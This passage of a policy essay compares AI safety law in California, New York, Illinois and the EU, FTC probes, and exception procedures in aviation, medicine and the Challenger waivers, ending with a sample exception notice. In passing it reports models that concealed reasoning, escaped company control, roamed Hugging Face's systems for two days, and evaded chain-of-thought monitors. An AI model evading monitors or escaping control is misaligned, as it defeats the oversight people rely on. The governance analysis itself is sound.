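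OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers some internal work, because its safeguards for Critical models apply during development "irrespective of deployment plans". OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to comply with Californian and European law, applies to models deployed externally, and to internal deployment only in some cases, where a model might get around human oversight. Anthropic's policy is broader, but it gives the company 30 days to publish an analysis after finding that an internal model is significantly riskier, which is much longer than the two days the agents spent inside Hugging Face's systems.

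Internal deployment has some safety advantages. The company knows every user, can record everything the model does, and can withdraw it without breaking a promise to customers. OpenAI monitors all internal deployments that use tools, and says it can stop a research job from producing more output within 35 seconds of an order to do so. These advantages support a small, closely monitored deployment for a purpose that justifies the risk, such as finding flaws in the company's own defences. They are a weaker argument for giving every employee an unproven assistant to save time.

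### Staff warnings about unreleased models

Axios's November 2026 report on models that concealed their reasoning also said employees of Anthropic and OpenAI had warned that some unreleased models were too dangerous to release. According to IBTimes UK, Axios's more than two dozen sources described tests in which the models had become difficult or at times impossible to control. Some employees thought the problems were fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Some also feared that executives would put profits ahead of safety.

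Outsiders can't easily check these anonymous accounts, and two dozen people may not represent the staff of two large companies. But the escapes OpenAI had already acknowledged make the claims about control more credible. The sources also disagreed with each other, which suggests that people with inside knowledge had not agreed on whether the companies should continue.

Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*. Keeping the models internal would prevent customers from misusing them, but would not address the risk of a model escaping the company's control. The public might also learn less, since developers publish much of their safety evidence when they release a model.

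OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. That answers only part of the warning, because slower releases don't protect anyone from a model the company continues to use internally. Anthropic addressed the problem more directly, saying that keeping a model internal did not make it safe and that it might hold back even if that put it at a disadvantage. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* reports that Anthropic had also delayed the start of training for a recent model to strengthen security. Of the measures the two companies mentioned, only this delay clearly took effect before there was a new model to contain.

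## Where AI law requires disclosure and where it requires safety

Since 2026, a developer that releases a model below its own safety standard may be breaking the law in California, even if it discloses the shortfall. Before then, it was mainly breaking its own promise.

Some AI laws require a developer only to publish information. Others require it to follow its published safety policy, undergo an outside audit, or decide whether the risk is acceptable before proceeding. A developer can comply with the first kind of law by disclosing a shortfall, but not with the others.

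| Rule | Main demand on the largest developers | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety policy and comply with it | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | The same, with faster incident reports | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | The same, with a yearly outside audit | Registration starts on 1 January 2027, policy and audit duties on 1 January 2028 |
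| EU Code of Practice | Decide whether the risk is acceptable before proceeding | Voluntary, but the European Commission can enforce the AI Act behind it |
| White House accord | Internal controls and an outside auditor | Voluntary, signed on 29 September 2026 |

### California's duty to follow the published policy

*California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, presents SB 53 as a law about disclosure, reporting and transparency, which fairly describes most of it. A frontier developer with annual revenue of $500 million or less is required to publish only basic facts about each new model, such as its release date, languages and intended uses.

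*California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), AGORA's archive copy of the statute, also requires larger developers to write, publish and "comply with" a framework for managing catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control.

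SB 53 requires the framework to describe how the developer sets capability thresholds, applies safeguards, and reviews them before deploying a model or using it extensively inside the company. But the law doesn't limit how dangerous the model may be. The developer chooses the standard, and the state can penalise the developer for not following it.

Suppose the company with 3,000 clean tests is large enough for this duty, and its framework requires it to meet its standard for catastrophic failures before any release. It releases the model without meeting that standard and publishes its test results. Publishing them helps it meet a separate duty to summarise its risk assessments by the time of release. However, the company has not complied with its framework, and SB 53 does not exempt a developer that admits this. The published results would give California's Attorney General good evidence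 of a violation.

| What the developer does when it releases below its standard | Duty to follow the framework | Duty not to mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Claims that it met the standard | Broken | Broken, unless the claim was reasonable and made in good faith |
| Discloses the shortfall accurately | Probably broken | Kept |
| Meets the conditions of an exception already in the framework | Kept | Kept, if it describes the decision accurately |
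| Amends the framework first | Kept, if the amendment permits the release | Kept, if it gives its real reasons |

The good-faith exemption covers only false statements. A developer that honestly but wrongly believed it had followed its framework might avoid a penalty for saying so, but could still face one for not following it.

An exception clause is the developer's easiest way to stay within the law. But once the clause is part of the framework, its conditions become enforceable too. If it requires a board vote or a public acknowledgement, a developer that skips that step fails to comply.

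SB 53 also limits the argument from marginal risk. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that people can already get in much the same form, but only "from a source other than a foundation model". A developer can therefore use this exclusion if a textbook contains the same dangerous instructions, but not if the only other source is a competitor's chatbot.

### Lowering the standard before the release

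Under SB 53, a developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law sets no waiting period and does not require anyone outside the company to approve the change. A company could apparently lower its standard, release a model the same day and publish its justification up to 30 days later. The statute does not settle whether the old version binds the company until it publishes the new one, but the Attorney General might argue that it does, because the framework the company must comply with is also the one it must publish.

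Amending the standard first weakens the company's duty to follow it considerably, but the duty still has some force. The company must publish its reasons for the change, and it breaks the law if they are materially misleading. It also may not retaliate against employees responsible for managing the most serious risks if they report violations to the Attorney General. These rules make it harder to abandon a standard quietly, but they do little to stop a company that is candid about why it is lowering one, because SB 53 sets no minimum safety standard.

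The duty to comply also gives developers a reason to make vague promises, because the Attorney General would find it much harder to prove that a developer had broken a promise to use "appropriate" safeguards than a promise that specified a number.

Penalties under SB 53 depend on severity, up to $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue for them. They apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so the maximum for one violation is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue for any of them. Lawmakers cut that maximum from $10 million while the bill was under discussion, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The law does not provide for ordering a developer to withdraw a model, so a developer could treat the penalty as a cost of releasing early. However, losing customers and staff over an openly illegal release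 might hurt the developer more than the fines.

### OpenAI's separate document for legal compliance

The Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI (2026) published on 28 May, covers what regulators require. OpenAI described its older Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach, including practices that go beyond the law, and does not use it to comply with SB 53. If OpenAI broke a promise that appears only in the Preparedness Framework, it might not violate SB 53's duty to comply, although a misleading statement about that promise could still violate SB 53. The Midas Project's allegation that OpenAI skipped risk assessments it had committed to publish may therefore depend on which document contains the commitment.

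Having two separate frameworks could also constrain OpenAI. Its exception for a rival's unsafe release is in the Preparedness Framework, and the newer Frontier Governance Framework has no equivalent. Under the newer framework, OpenAI does not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels unless further measures "sufficiently minimize risk". To use its exception lawfully in California, OpenAI would have to find the risk acceptable anyway or amend the Frontier Governance Framework.

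OpenAI would have wide discretion to find the risk acceptable. The document gives no figure for acceptable risk, and the company uses "holistic judgment" to decide whether a model has reached a higher tier of danger. For loss of control, the second of three tiers includes models that can reliably evade detection, even by monitors that read their chain of thought. In OpenAI's tests, Astra could sometimes do this when told to. OpenAI would decide whether Astra does it reliably enough to meet that tier's definition, and it calls most of these tiers exploratory.

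OpenAI also promises to document why it considers a model's risk acceptable and the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. Publishing these conditions would help outsiders tell when the company should reconsider a release, but OpenAI promises only to document them.

### Europe's judgement about acceptable risk

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on providers of the most advanced general-purpose models, which it calls models with systemic risk. Providers can meet these duties by signing and following a Code of Practice or by other appropriate methods (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025).

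The Code's fourth commitment, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, commits each signatory to setting criteria for acceptable risk and determining whether its model meets them. The signatory then uses the result to decide whether to continue developing the model, put it on the market or use it. It must also maintain safeguards throughout the model's life to keep the risk acceptable.

This goes further than California's duty, under which a developer could fully follow a permissive framework without ever concluding that its model was safe enough. A European signatory has to reach a conclusion about the risk, and disclosing that the evidence is missing does not meet that requirement.

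The weakness is that the signatory writes its own criteria, although the Code limits how casually it can apply them. In the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), signatories recognise that they will often need methods at least as good as the state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. The company with 3,000 clean tests could not use that exemption, because its tests cannot rule out a failure rate ten times higher than its standard allows.

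Signatories to the Code report their assessments to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees these models. OpenAI has promised to update its report if it has reason to believe that the basis for accepting a model's risk has been materially undermined, and to draw up a corrective plan if it finds that it has not followed the Code.

A signatory that proceeded without finding the risk acceptable would break a voluntary commitment but would not automatically breach the AI Act. It would, however, lose its simplest way to show compliance with the Act, and would have to show another way that it had dealt with the risk. An honest report to the AI Office might make that harder, because it would give the Office evidence against the company.

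Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to request information, demand access to a model, and have a model recalled. The AI Act also allows fines of up to 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of $10 billion, 3% is $300 million, or 300 times California's maximum for one violation. The power to recall a model matters more for safety than the fines do, because a fine alone can leave an unsafe model in use. By December 2026 the Commission had held these powers for only four months, too short a time to tell how readily it will use them against a candid developer.

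### New York's abandoned ban

New York nearly prohibited unsafe releases. The version of the RAISE Act that its legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred large developers from deploying a model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025). Critical harm included the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, according to National Law Review.

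Under that rule, disclosing a danger would not have excused a developer, and might have shown that the developer knew about it. The ban would also have applied if the developer's own policy permitted the release. The drawback was that the word "unreasonable" would have left a developer whose model had a borderline capability uncertain whether it could release the model, and a court might have decided only after the harm.

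The New York Legislature's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) drops the ban and largely follows California's law, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes. From 1 January 2027, large developers will have to publish a framework and comply with it. They can change the framework on the same terms as in California, by publishing the new version and their reasons within 30 days.

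New York's law is stricter than California's in some details. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it has occurred, compared with 15 days from discovery in California. A second violation can carry a penalty of up to $3 million. A new office in the state's financial regulator can also make rules and consider requiring developers to report or publish more, so the requirements could become stricter without new legislation.

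The amended act still bars large developers from deploying a frontier model, but only if they haven't filed a disclosure statement or paid their share of the office's costs. The statement lists the company's owners, addresses and contacts, and does not have to mention the safety of any model.

### Illinois's outside audit

The Governor of Illinois signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *Illinois Governor signed Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315)*, 2026). It is the only one of the three state laws that requires independent audits (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). An earlier draft of California's SB 53 would also have required them, but only from 2030, to give the young auditing industry time to grow, according to another analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

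The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* will require large developers to hire an auditor every year from 2028. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay may not depend on the result. The auditor can read unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the act. Its report must describe any material deviation from the act's requirements, give the reason for it, and recommend improvements. The developer must publish the report, with redactions, within 30 days.

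If the company in the running example were audited in Illinois, the auditor would presumably report the 27,000 missing tests and the company's reason for going ahead without them. This resembles the "comply or explain" system for companies listed in London, with two improvements. An outsider writes the explanation, so boilerplate is less likely, and a good explanation does not excuse the violation. The company could still owe $1 million, or $3 million if it had broken the law before.

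The law firm Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes a shift from requiring companies to document how they manage risk to requiring them to show that their processes work. That is true of compliance, but an auditor could find a developer with a very weak framework fully compliant. The audit also comes too late to affect many releases, because a model released just after one audit could be in use for most of a year before the next.

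### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord on advanced AI. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. These resemble parts of the Illinois law, but the companies can ignore them without breaking any law. Federal law can pre-empt California's SB 53, but a voluntary accord cannot, so the companies must still comply with the state law.

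The accord could gain some legal force indirectly, because a company that advertised its compliance to customers and then ignored the accord might have deceived them.

### A true disclosure beside a claim of safety

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can sue companies for deceptive or unfair practices, whether or not an AI law applies. Under its 1983 policy statement on deception, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their choices. The FTC looks at the overall impression the claim gives. Accurate details further down the page may not correct a misleading headline, because a reasonable customer may not read past it.

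OpenAI's claim on its launch page that Astra was the world's most aligned model would be a hard case. OpenAI could argue that customers don't take such superlatives literally, and that Astra did behave better than its predecessor in most tests. The FTC could reply that customers can't measure alignment themselves, and that a company needs evidence for a factual claim before making it. OpenAI lacked that evidence for its competitors' models. The caveats in OpenAI's technical report probably wouldn't decide the case on their own.

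A developer can avoid this problem by disclosing the shortfall next to its claim of safety, or by making no such claim, but neither makes the model safer. The rule against unfair practices comes closer to requiring safety. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause consumers substantial injury that they can't reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh. Disclosure helps the developer under this rule only if customers can use it to avoid the injury. They can use a warning to avoid losing files, but not to avoid a pandemic.

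The FTC confirmed on 30 September 2026 that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. As of the next day, it had not said whether it had found any violation, according to Keith (2026), *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*. About two weeks later, it sent civil subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The subpoenas are requests for evidence, not accusations that either company broke the law. The day before the FTC sent them, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI under consumer-protection laws, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*.

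The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms* reports that the FTC is investigating whether the companies made misleading claims about safety and whether they took reasonable precautions. The FTC has asked for marketing materials and internal records of safety incidents and safeguards, so it could compare what the companies told customers with what their staff knew, which nobody can do from the published reports alone.

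## How aviation, medicine and spaceflight grant exceptions, and what an AI exception would need

The FTC and the state attorneys general are examining decisions that AI companies have already made. In aviation and medicine, a company that can't meet an American safety rule usually has to ask a regulator for permission before it goes ahead. The table compares three procedures for requesting that permission.

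| | Aviation exemption | Emergency use authorisation | Accelerated approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who applies | A person or company bound by the rule | A drug company or, often, a government department | A drug company |
| What the applicant must show | A benefit to the public, and either no harm to safety or an equal level of safety | The product may work, its benefits outweigh its risks, and no adequate approved alternative is available | The drug improves an indirect measure that probably predicts a real benefit |
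| Who decides | The aviation regulator | The medicines regulator, once the health secretary has declared that circumstances justify emergency use | The medicines regulator |
| What the public learns | A summary of the request, normally with a chance to comment | The regulator's reasons, the known risks, and what remains unknown | How uncertain the benefit is, on the drug's label |
| When permission ends | On its expiry date, unless the regulator extends it | When the declaration ends or the regulator revokes permission | When the regulator withdraws the drug or grants regular approval |

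### Equal safety by another route

Someone who wants an exemption from an aviation rule petitions the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). According to the FAA's *Petition for Exemption or Rulemaking FAQ*, the petition must name the rule, state how much relief the petitioner wants, and explain how the exemption would benefit the public as a whole. It must also argue either that the exemption would not adversely affect safety or that it would provide at least as much safety as the rule does.

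Suppose a rule requires every aircraft to carry its flight manual on board. A small drone has nobody on board to read it, so the operator could ask to keep the manual with the pilot on the ground. This exception would not put anyone in more danger.

The company with 3,000 clean tests could not easily write such a petition, because leaving the remaining tests undone is no reason to expect equal safety. It would do better to offer a different protection. If the model's only serious failure is deleting files, the company could route every deletion through a separate program that keeps a copy for 30 days. Even a model that failed once in 1,000 tasks would then cause few permanent losses, and a regulator could test the copying program without waiting for another 27,000 tasks.

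The FAA normally publishes a summary of a petition for an exemption and asks for comments. It can skip this step when it has good cause not to delay, under rules reproduced in a training document by ARSA (2023), an aircraft repair trade association. The FAA considers whether delay would hurt the petitioner and whether the exemption would set a precedent. AI developers have particular reason to worry about precedents because some of their policies let them lower safeguards when a rival does.

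An aviation exemption also expires. The FAA's *Petition for Exemption or Rulemaking* explains that a holder who wants to keep it must petition for an extension before then. The FAA can therefore end an exemption by taking no action.

### Emergency use of unapproved medicines

In some emergencies the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can allow people to use a drug, vaccine or medical test that it hasn't approved. The procedure in the FDA's *Emergency Use Authorization of Medical Products and Related Authorities* (2017) requires decisions by two officials. The health secretary first declares that circumstances justify emergency use. The head of the FDA then decides whether a particular product qualifies, which it does only if all of these are true:

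- the threat can cause a serious or life-threatening disease;
- the product "may be effective", which takes less evidence than ordinary approval;
- its known and potential benefits outweigh its known and potential risks;
- there is no adequate, approved and available alternative.

An AI developer that uses an exception clause because of a rival's release both declares that circumstances have changed and authorises its own product. The two American officials are not fully independent of each other, since the FDA is part of the health secretary's department, but neither runs the company that sells the product.

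Most AI releases would fail the condition about alternatives. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, its customers already had GPT-5.6 Sol, which was less capable but easier to monitor. OpenAI would have had to identify an urgent need that Sol could not meet. It might have found one among people who defend critical computer systems, but that need would have justified giving Astra to them, not to the general public.

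The FDA can limit who distributes a product, who receives it and how the manufacturer advertises it. For unapproved products, it also requires monitoring for harmful effects, as far as the emergency allows. Recipients are told the main risks, how much is unknown, and that they can refuse. The FDA publishes its reasons for each authorisation. Disclosure is therefore one condition of authorisation, in addition to the FDA's own judgement that the product is worth the risk. The option to refuse offers more protection with a medicine than with an AI model, because a drug mostly affects the person who takes it.

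An authorisation lasts only as long as the declaration behind it, and the FDA can revoke it earlier. If an authorisation lasts more than a year, the FDA must explain to the manufacturer in writing what is preventing full approval and what the agency and the manufacturer must each do about it.

In March 2020 the FDA relaxed this procedure for COVID-19 antibody tests. Manufacturers could sell a test without individual authorisation if they had validated it, according to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals. The number of tests on the market rose from 37 at the end of March to about 164 at the end of April, the trade magazine MD+DI reported. Many did not work well, according to CNN.

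Two senior FDA officials, Jeffrey Shuren and Timothy Stenzel, later called the policy "flawed". They wrote that the FDA should not let tests onto the market without authorisation, Fierce Biotech reported. Their verdict is more credible because officials rarely gain by admitting that their own policy failed. The manufacturers had been in much the same position as an AI developer hurriedly assessing its own model. Individual review was also fast enough to be practical, since 40 commercial antibody tests had authorisation by August, according to the case study *Antibody (Serology) Tests for COVID-19*.

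### Approval first, better evidence later

Accelerated approval, which covers drugs for serious conditions, is the closest match to the case of an AI developer that has some evidence of safety and promises more. Researchers may have to follow patients for years to show that a cancer drug helps people live longer, but they can see much sooner whether it shrinks tumours. The U.S. Code's *Expedited approval of drugs for serious or life-threatening diseases or conditions* allows the FDA to approve a drug based on an indirect measure like this if the measure is "reasonably likely" to predict a real benefit.

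The FDA normally requires the company to confirm the benefit in a further trial. The agency must set the conditions for that trial, which may include a target completion date, no later than the day it approves the drug. It can also require the trial to be under way before approval. It may withdraw the drug through a faster procedure than usual if the company does not pursue the trial diligently, the trial fails, other evidence does not show the drug to be safe or effective, or the company promotes the drug misleadingly. RAPS reports that the label must meanwhile describe the uncertainty about the drug's benefits.

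In *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* (*JAMA*, 2024), Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff examined 46 cancer-drug uses that received accelerated approval between 2013 and 2017. More than five years later, trials had shown longer survival or better quality of life for 20 of them (43%) and neither for 19 (41%). Results for the other seven (15%) were not yet available.

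The FDA had nevertheless given regular approval to 29 of the 46 uses, so at least nine gained it without evidence from the promised trials that patients lived longer or better, the benefits that matter most to them. Some of those drugs may still help, for instance by slowing a tumour's growth.

*Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs* (American Association for Cancer Research, 2024) quotes Edward Cliff as saying that the FDA gives up "significant leverage" when it converts an accelerated approval to a regular one. Until then, the company needs good results to secure its product's future. Like a company after conversion, an AI developer that has already released its model to everyone has a weak incentive to finish its tests.

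Refusing all early approvals would also have shortened some patients' lives. Naci, Shahzad and colleagues (2025), in *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs*, estimated that early access added about 76,000 years of life among about 179,000 patients in Medicare, the American public health insurance programme for older people. That is an average of roughly five months per patient, but three approvals accounted for 68% of the gain, and fewer than half of the patients received a drug for a use that improved survival. Early access also cost Medicare an extra $20.1 billion.

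These results support early permission only if the FDA later separates the few very good drugs from the rest. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* found that companies finished their confirmatory trials faster when they had begun them before approval. The link may not be causal, because companies with better drugs may start their trials earlier. Still, an AI developer is more believable if it has already hired its testers than if it promises to look for them after launch.

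Withdrawal has been the weakest part of the system. The FDA took 207 days to review Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, and more than four times as long to withdraw it, according to AgencyIQ's *Accelerated Removal*. Congress has since created a faster withdrawal procedure. But accelerated approval has no automatic end, so a company can keep selling a drug while its trial drags on. In the *JAMA* study, the seven uses still awaiting a decision had waited a median of 6.3 years.

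An AI exception could avoid this if it ended automatically on a fixed date. Withdrawing a drug can leave patients with nothing else to take, but most users of a withdrawn AI model could return to the previous one.

### Six waivers before Challenger

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Filing a petition for waiver* normally requires private companies that want a waiver from American launch rules to petition at least 60 days ahead and explain why the waiver will not jeopardise public safety. In 1985, a project manager in NASA's space shuttle programme could waive a launch restriction himself. In January 1986, the shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people aboard.

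Rubber O-rings sealed the joints of the shuttle's solid-fuel boosters. Since 1982, NASA had classified them as a part with no backup whose failure could destroy the shuttle, according to the Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident*. In 1985 engineers found erosion on the second of two rings in a nozzle joint, a sign that the first ring had failed. That July, Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project, imposed a launch constraint, which barred flights until someone had dealt with the problem, but he then waived it for six flights in a row.

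He had reasons in writing. A document in evidence at a Rogers Commission hearing cited a leak check before flight and small-scale tests in which O-rings had survived erosion. It recorded that NASA had lifted the constraint for each flight, and someone had written on it by hand that the project manager could lift the constraint.

These waivers had some features of a sound exception: NASA recorded the problem, gave reasons, and granted permission for only one flight at a time. But permission that expires after every flight offers little protection if it is easy to renew. The man who imposed the constraint also lifted it, and he could do so again for the next flight on much the same evidence. Engineers were still testing the joint, but the flights did not have to wait for the results.

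Three senior officials responsible for the launch did not know about the constraint or the waivers when they reviewed Challenger's readiness. Mulloy testified that everyone had known, but the Commission found no mention of the O-ring problem in several inches of paperwork for that flight. It concluded that the officials would very probably not have launched if they had known all the facts. This supports disclosure, at least to people with the power to stop a launch. It is weaker support for telling the public, because NASA's failure was one of internal communication.

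The night before Challenger's launch was forecast to be far colder than before any earlier flight. Engineers at Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against launching below 53 degrees Fahrenheit, but the company's managers reversed the recommendation. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, told the Commission he had been comfortable with earlier flights because conditions stayed within the range for which they had data. The cold took Challenger outside that range. A waiver should therefore state the conditions under which its reasons hold, so people know when it no longer applies.

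The sociologist Diane Vaughan gave a more troubling explanation in her 1996 book *The Challenger Launch Decision*, which Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* discusses. She argued that the people involved mostly followed NASA's rules. Each time an O-ring came back damaged from a successful flight, they accepted a little more damage as normal and judged the next flight by that looser standard, a process she called the normalisation of deviance. If she is right, better paperwork might not have saved Challenger, because the people who knew about the damage had already come to accept it.

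Some critics think Vaughan makes the disaster sound too innocent. Charles Perrow, another sociologist of accidents, objected that she attributed to culture what was really managers' use of power. *A Management Decision Overrides a Recommendation Not to Launch*, an engineer's account published by the Online Ethics Center, supports him, since the engineer spent the day before the launch trying to persuade managers not to go ahead. NASA was also under pressure to reach 24 flights a year.

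Vaughan's explanation fits the six waivers well, because the Commission found that the managers closest to the boosters believed they had ample margin. Perrow's better fits the night before the launch, when engineers objected and were overruled. At an AI company, staff might likewise get used to a model that occasionally hides what it has done, or executives might overrule staff who object. An outside decision-maker who applied a fixed standard would help with both problems, as long as the company could not overrule or replace that person.

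### Who could decide for an AI developer

AI has no equivalent of the FAA to handle requests for exceptions. California and New York let developers rewrite their own frameworks without outside approval, and signatories to Europe's Code of Practice judge for themselves whether a risk is acceptable. A developer can therefore object that it has no one to ask.

An AI developer could appoint an outside panel to rule on its requests for exceptions. It could do this before it had a particular model to defend, appointing the panel for a fixed term, promising it the full evidence, and agreeing to wait if the panel refused. Parts of this arrangement already exist. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release, and outside assessors now work inside the company, though none of the assessors decides whether a model may go ahead.

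A private panel would be weaker than a regulator, because the developer would choose its members and could later abolish it. But a large developer could make the arrangement harder to escape by requiring the panel's approval in the framework it publishes under California's SB 53. It would then risk a penalty for releasing a model without that approval, unless it amended the framework first.

The panel would also bind only the developer that created it, whereas aviation rules bind every airline. This would put a careful company at a disadvantage against reckless rivals. The disadvantage would be hard to bear if a refusal meant stopping for years, but much easier if the missing evidence took a month to collect.

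Early preparation could also address any objection from developers that AI moves too fast for outside approval. The FDA says it can authorise a product for an emergency "within hours or days" if it has already reviewed the evidence, and manufacturers can start sending data before there is an emergency. An AI panel could likewise follow a model from the early stages of training. A panel that already knew Astra might have used the 27 days between OpenAI's August warning and the launch to examine the safeguards.

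AI should be easier to regulate than medicine in one respect. A cancer trial may take years, but outside testers could finish the company's missing tests in 27 days, so an exception could last only weeks. Models also change quickly, which is a reason to tie each exception to one version, so that further training ends the permission. These advantages disappear when the failure is too rare or too dangerous to measure in tests.

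### Capping use at a million tasks

An exception can limit harm by limiting use. Suppose the company's standard allows 1 serious failure in 10,000 tasks, and it expects customers to give the model 10 million tasks while the exception lasts. A model exactly at the limit would fail about 1,000 times:

10,000,000 × 1/10,000 = 1,000

The company has 3,000 clean tests, which by the 3/n rule rule out only failure rates above 1 in 1,000. At that rate, 10 million tasks would produce 10,000 failures. To keep the total at 1,000, the company has to cap use at 1 million tasks:

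1,000,000 × 1/1,000 = 1,000

More generally, the cap is the planned number of tasks multiplied by the permitted failure rate and divided by the highest rate the tests leave open. The total number of failures stays within the standard, but each customer's experience does not, as these figures for someone who gives the model 1,000 tasks show:

| | Model at the standard's limit | Below standard, no cap | Below standard, capped |
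|---|---|---|---|
| Failure rate | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Total tasks | 10 million | 10 million | 1 million |
| Expected failures in total | 1,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Expected failures for this customer | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |
| Chance that this customer has at least one | 9.5% | 63% | 63% |

The cap protects the nine in ten customers who don't get the model, but the rest face ten times the permitted risk on every task. The company could instead give all 10,000 customers access and limit each to 100 tasks. Each customer would then average 0.1 failures, as the standard permits, but would get only a tenth of the use.

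The company must therefore justify exposing the people it selects. It should choose volunteers who can protect themselves, such as programmers who keep backups.

The company can reduce the harm further by stopping early. Suppose 1,000 customers use up the million tasks evenly over 30 days, and the company promises to withdraw the model if they report more than 20 failures in a day. At 1 failure in 1,000 tasks, they would have about 33 on the first day, and the rule would stop the model that day about 99% of the time. A model that failed at only twice the permitted rate would almost never trigger the rule, but the million-task cap would limit it to about 200 failures. The stopping rule depends on customers noticing and reporting failures, which is realistic for deleted files but not for subtle lies.

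None of this works if a single failure could cause a catastrophe. No sensible standard would permit 1,000 of those. Suppose instead that it allows at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of one catastrophic failure over the whole release. If 3,000 clean tests are the only evidence, each task could have a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing one. The cap would then be:

1/10,000 ÷ 1/1,000 = 0.1 tasks

The company could not let customers run even one task. It would probably object that the true chance of a catastrophe is far below 1 in 1,000, and it would probably be right. But it would need other evidence to show this, such as evidence that the model lacks the knowledge to help make a weapon.

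A cap also relies on customers' tasks being a random sample. Someone trying to make a weapon would use his share of the million tasks for that purpose, and one good answer might be enough. Removing the dangerous ability or admitting only trusted users would reduce this risk more reliably than a cap. A stopping rule would not help, because it takes effect only after a failure.

### A specimen notice

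An exception like this is suitable only for failures that people can notice, survive and repair. Even then, the company has to explain why its customers can't wait 27 days for the remaining tests. In the example below, the reason is that hospitals need to repair a security flaw that attackers are already exploiting. The company's published framework already allows exceptions with the panel's approval.

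> **Exception for version 4 of our coding assistant**
>
> Our standard requires evidence that the assistant destroys a user's files in fewer than 1 of every 10,000 tasks. We have run 3,000 test tasks without a loss, which rules out only rates above 1 in 1,000, so users may face ten times the risk we normally allow. We want to offer version 4 early to 1,000 hospital software engineers because attackers are exploiting a flaw that these engineers have been unable to repair with version 3. An outside panel, which we could not overrule, read our full test records and approved this use by four votes to one. We are publishing its reasons and the dissent with this notice. Every engineer has agreed to take part and may return to version 3 at any time. The hospitals will keep daily backups, and the engineers may use version 4 only on copies of software, never on patient records or live systems. Outside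 testers start today on the remaining 27,000 test tasks and will publish their results every day. We will withdraw version 4 immediately if they find three losses in their first 10,000 tasks, or if the engineers report more than 20 losses in one day. Permission starts on 1 March 2027 and ends after 1 million tasks or on 30 March, whichever comes first. Only the panel can renew it, and only on new evidence. It covers only this version and the loss of files, not any shortfall in our protections against catastrophic harm.
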